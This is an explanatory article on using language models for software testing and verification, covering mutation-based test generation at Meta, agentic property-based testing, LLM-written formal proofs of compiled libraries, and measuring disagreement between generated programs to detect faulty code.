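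In about a quarter of the mutants that Foster and colleagues examined by hand, the model had only added a comment, such as one announcing a bug, and left the working code unchanged. These comments could mislead the model when it judged equivalence in step 4, and on its own it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. When software first stripped out the added comments and removed identical copies, the whole step found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of the mutants it discarded were equivalent.

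Between 28 October and 31 December 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from products such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of these as real changes in behaviour, and ACH produced 571 new tests. Almost half of the tests (277) covered no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them. ACH's tests detected 15% of the mutants, compared with 2.4% for TestGen-LLM's.

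Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, the same rate as for TestGen-LLM. The rate was 90% at Messenger but only 56% at WhatsApp, a difference Foster and colleagues attribute to team culture. The engineers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely about privacy, and accepted many others because they covered new code or a tricky special case. The acceptance rates show how many tests engineers thought worth keeping, but the paper has no figures on how many real faults the tests have caught since.

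ACH has the same problem. Its instructions tell the model that the original class is correct, so the model can write tests that fail when someone fixes a fault already in the class.

### Tests that are meant to fail

ACH produces *hardening tests*, which pass now and which the team keeps to catch future faults. A *catching test* fails on a proposed change because the change contains a fault. The team cannot add a catching test to the test suite together with the faulty change, so either the developer fixes the change or the team discards the test.

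A tool can write catching tests for each change as it arrives, which Meta calls just-in-time testing. The tests only have to be ready before a human reviewer first looks at the change, and Harman and colleagues think eight hours is a realistic estimate of the time available.

To find a regression, a test-writing tool looks for a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. Such a test proves only that the behaviour changed, and the change may be intended. If a shop raises its threshold for free shipping from 50 to 60 euros, a test that expects free shipping at 55 euros will start to fail even though nothing is wrong. Someone therefore has to find out which of these tests reveal a real fault.

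In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of generating candidate tests. Both ran overnight on changes from the previous day that a separate model had rated high-risk. One of them, the "dodgy diff" workflow, assumes that the change is faulty. It treats the new code as a mutant of the old code and asks a model for tests that give different results on the two versions.

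In the intent-aware workflow, a model uses the code and the title and summary of the change to infer what the developer was trying to do, then lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each risk, it plants a matching fault in the old code to make a mutant, and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. Software then runs the tests on the actual change. If the developer made a mistake similar to one of the planted faults, a test may fail. In the shipping example, the model might list the risk that a change to vouchers breaks free shipping for customers who have none, and write a test for that.

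Becker and colleagues compared these workflows with tests that Meta's existing tools produced without information about the change, 22,126 tests in all.

| How the tests came about | Tests | Candidates | Share of tests | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By accident, while ACH was writing hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not reported |
| TestGen-LLM, no new coverage required | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
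| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

The paper's main result is a fourfold improvement over hardening tests. Of the tests from the two new workflows combined, 3.8% were candidates, about four times the rate for ACH and for TestGen-LLM when it had to add coverage. Compared with TestGen-LLM without that requirement, the improvement is only about twofold, and dodgy diff found candidates for barely more changes. The intent-aware workflow did clearly better than the rest. The factor of four counts candidates, nearly all of which were false alarms, although InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents it as an increase in bugs found.

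### False alarms and missed faults

Two kinds of automatic judge sorted the failing tests. In the first, several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rated how likely each failure was to reveal a bug, based on the test, the failure report, the code change and its inferred purpose. The second looked for fixed patterns. For example, a test that requires the code to call some function exactly three times probably fails for a trivial reason. A failure is more likely to reveal a bug if the developer meant only to tidy up the code, since tidying should not change what the code does.

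Engineers at Meta checked 600 candidates by hand and concluded that discarding those the language models rated lowest would save about 70% of the manual checking. The models were right about more than 98% of the candidates they dismissed. Becker and colleagues warn against giving that figure much weight, because a judge that dismissed everything would also have scored very high. They believe that the discarded candidates included no real faults, but did not measure this.

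From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team sent engineers short messages about the 41 most promising candidates, describing how the behaviour had changed and asking whether that was intended. Eight of the 41 were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, developers added safeguards to the code in two cases and abandoned the change in two. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real faults runs from about 10% to 34%.

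The other 33 reports were false alarms. Becker and colleagues say that dismissing one took an engineer no more than a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 would have taken less than three hours, or about 20 minutes for every real fault, which is little time to spend on preventing four serious failures. The engineers did not have to read any test code unless the change in behaviour surprised them, and they were asked about it while they still remembered the code change. Becker and colleagues also preferred questions that are quick to answer. An engineer can easily say whether a value should have switched from true to false, but may need far longer to decide whether it matters that a long list is now in a different order.

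This estimate leaves out the hours that Meta's team spent choosing which 41 candidates to report. It may also not hold at a larger scale. Forty-one messages in six weeks are easy to take seriously, but engineers who receive several a day, four fifths of them false, might start dismissing them with little thought. The developer must also know how the code is supposed to behave to answer the question, which is less certain when an agent wrote it.

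The number of faulty changes that went through without any test failing is also unknown. These workflows search only for regressions, so they are certain to miss faults where the new code wrongly keeps the old behavior. For example, before the shop introduced free shipping, every order cost 5 euros to ship. The first version of the new rule mistakenly still charged 5 euros on an order of exactly 50.00, so no test for that mistake could pass on the old code and fail on the new.

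Finding the fault takes a test based on what the manager wants. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes a small experiment with such tests, using ten bugs from Defects4J. Five models received a written requirement but no code, and the checks they wrote agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its fix, so it already described the behaviour in question. The shop manager's sentence, "orders over 50 euros ship free", would have led a model to the wrong test.

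## Can code be checked against general rules, by random inputs or by proof?

An ordinary test needs an expected answer for every input, and models often get those answers wrong. One way around this "oracle problem" is to state a rule that every correct output must obey. A computer can then test the code against the rule on thousands of inputs without needing their expected answers, and sometimes it can check a proof that the code obeys the rule for every input.

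### Rules in place of expected answers

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule (a property) and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. Some rules are *invariants*, which every output must satisfy. For example, a shipping fee is never negative, and filtering a list never makes it longer. Other rules are *round trips*, in which undoing an operation must restore the original. For example, saving an order to a file and reading it back should give the same order.

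*Metamorphic testing* uses rules that relate the outputs for two related inputs. This helps when nobody can work out the right answer, such as the shortest route for a van with 200 deliveries. Removing an address cannot make the shortest route longer, because the van could drive the old route without stopping there. If a customer cancels and the program's planned route grows from 212 to 215 kilometres, the new route is not the shortest. A tester can also compare a fast program's outputs with those of a slow one that she trusts.

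A program can obey a rule and still be wrong. A planner whose routes are all 10% too long passes the cancellation test every time. In the online shop, customers should never pay more for shipping on a larger order than on a smaller one. The code obeys this rule whether free shipping starts at exactly 50 euros or just above, so the rule can't settle which threshold the manager meant.

### One rule, worked through

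In Python, a dictionary is a table of keys and values, such as product names and prices. A library called AWS Lambda Powertools has a function, slice_dictionary, that splits a dictionary into chunks of a chosen size. Five products with a chunk size of 2 should give chunks of two, two and one. Whatever the dictionary, merging the chunks should give back the original. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, a test of this rule can look like this:

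```python
@given(dictionaries(text(min_size=1), integers()),
       integers(1, 20))
def test_chunks_recombine(d, n):
    merged = {}
    for chunk in slice_dictionary(d, n):
        merged.update(chunk)
    assert merged == d
```

The lines after "@given" describe the inputs, which are dictionaries with non-empty text keys and whole-number values, and chunk sizes from 1 to 20. Hypothesis generates 100 such inputs by default and runs the test on each. In 2025 slice_dictionary failed a test like this one. The function started each chunk from the beginning of the dictionary, so when it split five products into chunks of two, it returned the first two products three times and never returned the others.

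The first input that fails may have dozens of entries with long, odd keys, which makes the cause hard to see. Hypothesis therefore *shrinks* the input by deleting an entry, shortening a key or lowering a number, and then runs the test again. If the test still fails, it continues from the simpler input. Otherwise it tries a different simplification. For slice_dictionary, it arrived at a chunk size of 1 and a dictionary with two keys, "0" and "00", both with the value 0. The function had returned the entry for "0" twice. The test would pass with only one entry, which suggests the fault appears when the dictionary doesn't fit into one chunk.

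Nearly any large dictionary exposes this fault, but other faults are harder to trigger. The numerical library NumPy has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are always positive. When the requested mean was very large, rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative numbers. The test that found this fault used means of 100 million and above, and a test with everyday values could easily have missed it. By the formula for random testing, 100 independent random inputs that all pass rule out only failure rates above about 3% on inputs of that kind, at 95% confidence.

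### An agent that looks for rules

Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests, partly because good rules are hard to think of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave that job to an agent, which found both of the faults just described. The agent consists of a long written instruction for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in six steps:

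1. It determines whether its target is a file, a module (a unit of a Python package) or a single function.
2. It reads the documentation and the code, including other code that calls the target.
3. It proposes rules, each of which needs support in what it has read.
4. It writes the rules as Hypothesis tests.
5. It runs the tests. When one fails, the agent judges whether the program or the test is at fault, and in the second case it goes back to step 4. When one passes, it checks that the test was meaningful.
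6. If it is convinced that a fault is real, it writes a report with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a fix.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They picked 30 well-known packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 reports, which cost $5,474 in total, or $5.56 each.

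Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). They would have sent 32% of the 50 to the maintainers (interval 19% to 45%). They often disagreed before settling on a joint verdict. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so what counts as a valid bug is uncertain.

The paper's figure of $9.93 per valid bug comes from dividing the $5.56 cost per report by the 56% of sampled reports that were valid. That figure may be too low, because the sample came only from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. If none of the remaining 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. The paper's method gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. None of these figures includes the time people spend sorting good reports from bad.

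Ranking the reports reduces that work. Claude Opus 4.1, which had also powered the agent, graded all of them against a revised 15-point scheme, and 21 received full marks. Of those, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. The researchers reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged three fixes, including those for NumPy and slice_dictionary.

### When the agent has the wrong rule

Many false alarms arise because the agent can't tell a mistake from a deliberate design choice. The web library `requests` has a type called `LookupDict`, built on Python's ordinary dictionary. The agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary and found it did not. Somebody had raised the same point in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that `LookupDict` was never meant to behave like one.

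Another report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent's rule was that Easter falls on a Sunday, but for the year 2480 the function returned a Friday. The maintainers explained that in the mode tested, the function gives the date in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that this was confusing. The test printed in the report couldn't have caught a wrong date, because it ignored all errors, including the one that Python raises when a rule fails.

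A faulty rule can also reveal a real bug. A function called item_hash computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data, but a coding mistake made it return the same fingerprint for every list. The agent's rule was that different lists must have different fingerprints. Its proposed fix sorts the list's contents first, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] would still share a fingerprint and the agent's own test would still fail. Only someone who knows what the function is for can decide whether the order of a list matters. If it does, the fix is wrong; otherwise, the rule is too strict.

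Claude Opus 4.1 was released in August 2025, and later models may need less guidance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

### From "no counterexample" to "for all inputs"

Random testing can show that slice_dictionary breaks its rule, but it can't cover the infinitely many possible dictionaries. A proof can show that the repaired version, which keeps track of where the last chunk ended, always follows the rule. The claim to prove is that, for any dictionary with m entries in a fixed order and any chunk size n of at least 1, the merged result after k chunks contains exactly the first min(kn, m) entries.

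- Before the first chunk, k is 0 and the merged result is empty, so the claim holds.
- If it holds after k chunks, the next chunk adds the next n entries, or whatever is left. The claim then holds after k + 1 chunks.
- The function produces m/n chunks, rounded up. That number times n is at least m, so by the end the merged result contains all m entries.

The same argument fails for the old function. If the dictionary is larger than one chunk, the second chunk adds nothing new, so the middle step is false.

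People miss gaps in such arguments, especially long ones, so they have computers check them. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as a combination of code, specification and proof. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for the Rust language, the programmer adds a claim like the one above to the code as a *loop invariant*. An automatic solver then tries to complete the proof. If it fails, the programmer has to supply more hints, which takes a knowledge of logic that most developers lack, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

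In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the author guides the proof step by step, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the result. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

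When a prover fails to find a proof, the program may be wrong, or it may be right and the proof too hard to find. Rice's theorem implies that no prover can settle every case.

### What a proof relies on

Someone who doubts a bug report can run the program on the failing input. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a mistake in anything the proof assumes to be correct can invalidate the whole claim. Keles lists three such things: the definitions in the specification, the model of the system under study, and the prover.

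The prover is probably the least worrying of these, because kernels are small and different people can each write their own. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A proof about source code does not cover errors made by the compiler that translates it, or errors in the runtime, the supporting code that a finished program needs in order to run. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes *fuzzing* a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means feeding it large numbers of random or altered inputs until something breaks. This exposed a buffer overflow (an access beyond the memory set aside for some data) in Lean's runtime. A second bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. A commenter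 on Hacker News objected to the title, since both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered and Lean's kernel was not at fault. The objection is fair, but both bugs could still have affected anyone running the program.

Some recent projects avoid relying on the compiler by proving properties of the machine code it produces. They depend instead on a model of the processor and the operating system. Keles considers this an improvement because one such model serves many programming languages, but he says a huge amount must still be trusted.

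Random testing can also check the assumptions behind a proof. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for safety proofs that accompany small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. The proof about Keel assumes that a real compiler and real memory behave as its model describes. To test this assumption, the researchers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to an existing, unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Fuzzing found five bugs in the other checker, two of which nothing else had found.

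### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem in a few weeks. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had at least one *fuzz harness*, a small program that passes an input to the library. Running a harness on random inputs is a property-based test of a very simple rule, that the program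 must not crash. Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that rule for all inputs up to a certain size.

In *Pre-QED* (2026), a compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. Software combines that program with mathematical descriptions of RISC-V and Linux to generate the statement to be proved, so nobody writes a specification by hand. Claude then constructs a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

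*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, though Keles speaks of a billion. By OpenNET's figures, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for a person to read, but a kernel can check it instead. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

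EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a narrower guarantee than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests. It covers 239 harnesses and inputs under 64 megabytes. For each such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The guarantee applies to a program that does one thing at a time, on a modelled RISC-V machine with a fixed amount of memory. Claude could not verify some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications as well.

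A program can meet these conditions and still give wrong answers. The old slice_dictionary returned the wrong chunks but never crashed, so a proof that it couldn't crash would have succeeded unless the harness also compared the chunks with the original.

*Pre-QED* adds that each proof covers only one way of using the library, so it can hold even when the library has a bug. If a harness for slice_dictionary always asked for chunks of 100 and never supplied more than 100 entries, everything would fit into the first chunk, and even the recombination rule could be proved for the old function. *Pre-QED* therefore proposes harnesses that model every legal use of a library. These are harder to prove, and the researchers have released theirs as open challenges.

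The comparison with seL4 also needs care because its proofs establish that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is far more than not crashing. But models can also prove more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to the published standard for the format.

Other groups have since published similar work. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The proof covers a small program built for the purpose, which handles two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

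Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, and a proof about one compiled program does not carry over to another. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of a Linux program on x86.

### How often models succeed

Benchmark results are less impressive than those of these projects, though they are also older. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so the success rates can't be used to compare them. On an earlier Dafny benchmark that requires only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96%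 in a year.

Those models were given the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) also asked models to write the specification, using 1,006 problems from programming competitions, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus. The table gives the results for the strongest of ten models in May 2026.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description in English | 97.5% |
| Write the formal specification | 57.2% |
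| Write the proof | 13.8% |
| Do all three | 6.8% |

The figure for proofs is probably out of date, since Claude was proving properties of real compiled libraries by October. The figure for specifications is less clearly out of date, because software generated the specifications in that project from existing tests. The benchmark tasks are also short and self-contained, while most changes in a company's codebase depend on a lot of other code.

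### Does proof only move the problem?

A common objection to proof is that it shows only that code meets its specification, and checking that the specification is right may be no easier than checking the code. Even for a simple task like sorting a list of numbers, the specification is easy to get wrong. The obvious rule is that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list obeys this rule, and a proof assistant will confirm that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

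Repairing the specification takes more than one attempt. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it, and the last column shows the output for the list [3, 1, 3].

| Requirement | A program that meets all requirements so far | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are in ascending order | returns an empty list | [] |
| Every value in the input occurs in the output, and no others | sorts, but drops duplicates | [1, 3] |
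| The output is as long as the input | drops duplicates, then fills up with copies of the smallest number | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] |

Maaz and colleagues' instructions to their agent give the rule from the second row as an example of a good property to test. Random inputs would not reveal that the rule is too weak, because a program that drops duplicates satisfies it on every list. The objection therefore applies to property-based testing and ordinary tests as much as to proof.

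Serious work also has gaps between what is claimed and what is proved. Of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers in October 2026, about 38 did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The kernel had checked those proofs, but they proved something else. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) discusses a bug in a system whose makers had announced that all its core components were formally verified. The verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts. Keles would like people to name the property they have proved instead of saying "formally verified software".

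The best reply to the objection is that a specification can be much shorter than the code, so people can read it even when they can't read the code. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a customer who had a 1,500-page document and needed a faster program that followed it. Theorem condensed the document into an executable specification of a few hundred lines. Its system then generated 16,000 lines of code and checked that they matched the specification, and the customer put the code to use without reviewing it. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out how anyone established that a few hundred lines captured 1,500 pages. But a team could reasonably spend days on that question, and the answer would remain useful each time a model rewrote the code.

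The specification has to be readable. Succinct, the company behind SP1 Hypercube, used Claude to formalise results from a paper. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, its account of the work, reports that the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were cluttered, and people had to read every line of them. The team spent most of its time revising them until they were clear.

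Teams can also test a specification, much as they test a test suite by planting faults in the code. They write a few plainly wrong programs, such as a sort that returns an empty list, and check whether the specification rejects them. This finds only the gaps that a person or model thinks to test for. Each problem in *VeriContest* comes with positive and negative examples that teams can use for this.

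Writing a formal specification can also expose bugs before anyone proves anything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, attribute the fixes to the need to spell out behaviour and assumptions, but say that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in blockchain software that formal verification exposed after leading models had missed them.

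Formalising a request doesn't help if the model misunderstands it. A model that takes the shop manager's "over 50 euros" literally will write "greater than 50" into both the specification and the code, then correctly prove that the two agree.

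## What does disagreement between generated programs reveal?

A model that misreads a request can repeat the mistake in its code, its tests and its formal specification. But if it writes the program ten times from scratch, it may not make the same mistake every time. Suppose an agent writes a shipping function from the shop manager's sentence, "orders over 50 euros ship free", in each of ten separate sessions. A computer runs all ten functions on the same order totals. They agree at 40 and 60 euros, but at exactly 50 euros seven of them charge 5 euros for shipping and three charge nothing. The team can tell that some of the functions are wrong without having an expected answer, and it knows to ask the manager whether an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free.

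The general method is to have a model write several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs and group those that behave alike. Few projects could afford to write a program more than once when people wrote all the code, but a model can do it for a few cents.

### Incoherence and the error it implies

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what such disagreements prove. Take one task, and let f(x) be the right output for an input x. Let P be a program that the model generates for the task and X a random input from realistic use. The *pointwise error* is the probability that the program's output is wrong:

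E = Pr[P(X) ≠ f(X)].

*Incoherence* is the probability that two independently generated programs, P₁ and P₂, give different outputs:

I = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)].

Measuring E takes a test oracle, but anyone can estimate I by running the programs. The two are related. If P₁ and P₂ give different outputs on X, they can't both match f(X), so at least one is wrong. The probability that they differ is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one is wrong, which is at most E + E. Hence

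I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

Suppose ten programs run on the same input, and seven give one output, two give another and one gives a third. Two programs picked at random, allowing the same one twice, give matching outputs with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so incoherence is 0.46 and the error is at least half that, 0.23. The actual error is 0.3 if the seven are right, 0.8 if the two are right, 0.9 if the one is right, and 1 if none are. For a single input, counting gives a slightly better bound. At most one group can be right, so at least three of the ten programs are wrong, and the error is at least 0.3.

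Now suppose all ten programs give the same wrong output. Incoherence is 0, so the bound is only E ≥ 0, although the actual error is 1. Any disagreement proves that there is a fault, but comparing outputs can't detect an error that all the programs share.

More comparisons don't change this. If 2,995 comparisons show no difference, the formula used for random testing gives 95% confidence that the incoherence is below one in a thousand, but it gives no upper limit on the error. Each comparison would need two new programs, or 5,990 in all, so in practice researchers generate about ten programs and reuse them. The result then applies to those ten programs, and only approximately to the model that generated them.

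### How many faulty tasks it detects

Valentin and colleagues tried the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164). For each task, a model wrote ten programs, and a fuzzer produced 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's test inputs. A task counted as faulty if any of the outputs they checked differed from the reference solution's. On average, the programs disagreed on 69% of the faulty tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was 19% in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of these shared errors may come from the benchmarks, since a task description can be ambiguous or a reference solution wrong.

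More programs detect more faults, with diminishing returns. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Programs per task | Cost for all of MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Generating 50 programs instead of 10 takes five times as much computation and raises detection by about 9 percentage points on one benchmark and 11 on the other. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 takes almost no extra computation. It increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval.

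The averages combine very different results for individual models. Programs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that makes many mistakes, disagreed on more than 90% of its faulty tasks. The figures for Claude 4 Opus were 48% on MBPP and 30% on HumanEval, and those for Claude 4 Sonnet were lower still. Both Claude models made few mistakes, but they tended to repeat the ones they made. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this repetition, because DeepSeek's R1 was about as accurate and its programs disagreed on 65% and 75% of its faulty tasks, respectively. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. If newer models repeat their mistakes as often as the Claude models did, rerunning one model will reveal fewer than half of its faulty tasks.

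### Can a disagreement be a false alarm?

Valentin and colleagues state that their method never produces false positives. This follows from the bound, because if the error E is 0, the incoherence I must be 0 too. But the proof assumes that each input has exactly one right output. A van can drive the shortest route through 200 addresses in either direction. If five correct programs return the route clockwise and five return it anticlockwise, incoherence is 0.5 and the bound implies an error of at least 0.25, though every program is right. Comparing the lengths of the routes solves this, but someone has to notice that direction doesn't matter. The same problem arises when a program may return a list in any order or uses random numbers.

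Some inputs have no right output. For example, a fuzzer that alters order totals may try −3 euros. The manager has not specified what to do with that total, so two correct functions may handle it differently.

Even when each input has only one correct output, the guarantee is about the model's performance on the task, while a team usually wants to know whether a particular program is correct. If nine of ten programs are correct and one is wrong, the method correctly detects that the model makes mistakes on this task. But if the team then rejects one of the nine correct programs, the result is a false alarm about that program.

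### From groups to a score

Any disagreement is enough to flag a task, but a team with hundreds of flagged tasks needs to rank them. One measure is *semantic entropy*, which researchers first developed for answers in ordinary language. Put two programs in the same group if they behave alike on every input tried, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be each group's share of the programs. Then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

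H is 0 when all ten programs fall in one group, 0.80 when they split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, and ln 10, or 2.30, when they all behave differently.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) forms the groups by *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on a symbol that stands for any input. Given an order total t, one shipping function has a path that charges 0 if t > 50 and a path that charges 5 if t ≤ 50. Another function charges 0 if t ≥ 50 and 5 if t < 50. A solver searches for a total on which the fees differ and finds t = 50, which tests on random totals would usually miss.

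With five programs per problem from GPT-3.5, the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed was around −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. The probabilities that the model assigned to its programs were almost useless for predicting that share. But Sharma and David gave the solver only ten seconds to compare each pair of programs, and counted the two as equivalent if it found no difference in that time. Complicated programs can therefore look more alike than they are.

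*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of forming the groups. Running the programs on generated test inputs predicted correctness best. Symbolic execution often ran out of time, and it explored impossible inputs, such as lists of negative length, unless someone specified which inputs were valid.

Entropy ignores how much the groups differ. Two programs that differ on one input in a thousand count as just as far apart as two that never agree. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore measure the distance d between two groups as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, with reduced weights for some crashes. One of their scores, SDE, multiplies the shares of each pair of groups by the distance between them and adds up the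 results. The other, DSDE, uses only distances from the group that contains the program the user would receive:

DSDE = Σ pᵢ dᵢ, summed over all other groups.

Suppose the user would receive a program from the group of seven, the group of two differs from it on one input in ten, and the single program differs from it on every input. DSDE is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If the user would instead receive the single program, and it also differs from the group of two on every input, DSDE is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Unlike incoherence, DSDE therefore rates one particular program.

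He, Sharma and David tested the scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. They measured how often a failed program gets a higher score than a correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. With ten inputs, DSDE reached 0.81 to 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. With three programs and three inputs, it reached 0.78 and took about two seconds per task. They report 0.53 to 0.69 for the method of Valentin and colleagues.

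The formulas make that gap hard to explain. When no program crashes, SDE is exactly half the incoherence. In the 7–2–1 example it is 0.23, the same as the lower bound on the error. On the same programs and inputs, SDE and incoherence would therefore rank tasks in the same order, yet SDE scored 0.79 to 0.83. The gap must come from the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or how incoherence was computed, so it is weak evidence that measuring distance helps.

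BigCodeBench tasks often allow several valid outputs, so He, Sharma and David grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they met. DSDE reached only 0.67 on this benchmark. Most changes in a company's codebase probably resemble these tasks more than they resemble contest problems.

### Mixing models

None of these scores helps when one model repeats the same mistake. Wei and colleagues measured how often this happens on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. They had each of two small models write six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved in the same wrong way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

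Their remedy is to compute the entropy over programs from both models. Suppose model A's five programs all give one wrong answer, and model B's five all give another. Each model alone has an entropy of 0, but the ten programs together form two equal groups, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. In general, the entropy of the mixture is the average of the models' own entropies plus a term that measures how far their answers diverge. Here the average is 0, so all of the entropy comes from the divergence term.

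Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation with correctness from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave a correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.60 and −0.67 for the two models alone. Pairing two models from the same family helped less, and adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B gave almost no improvement.

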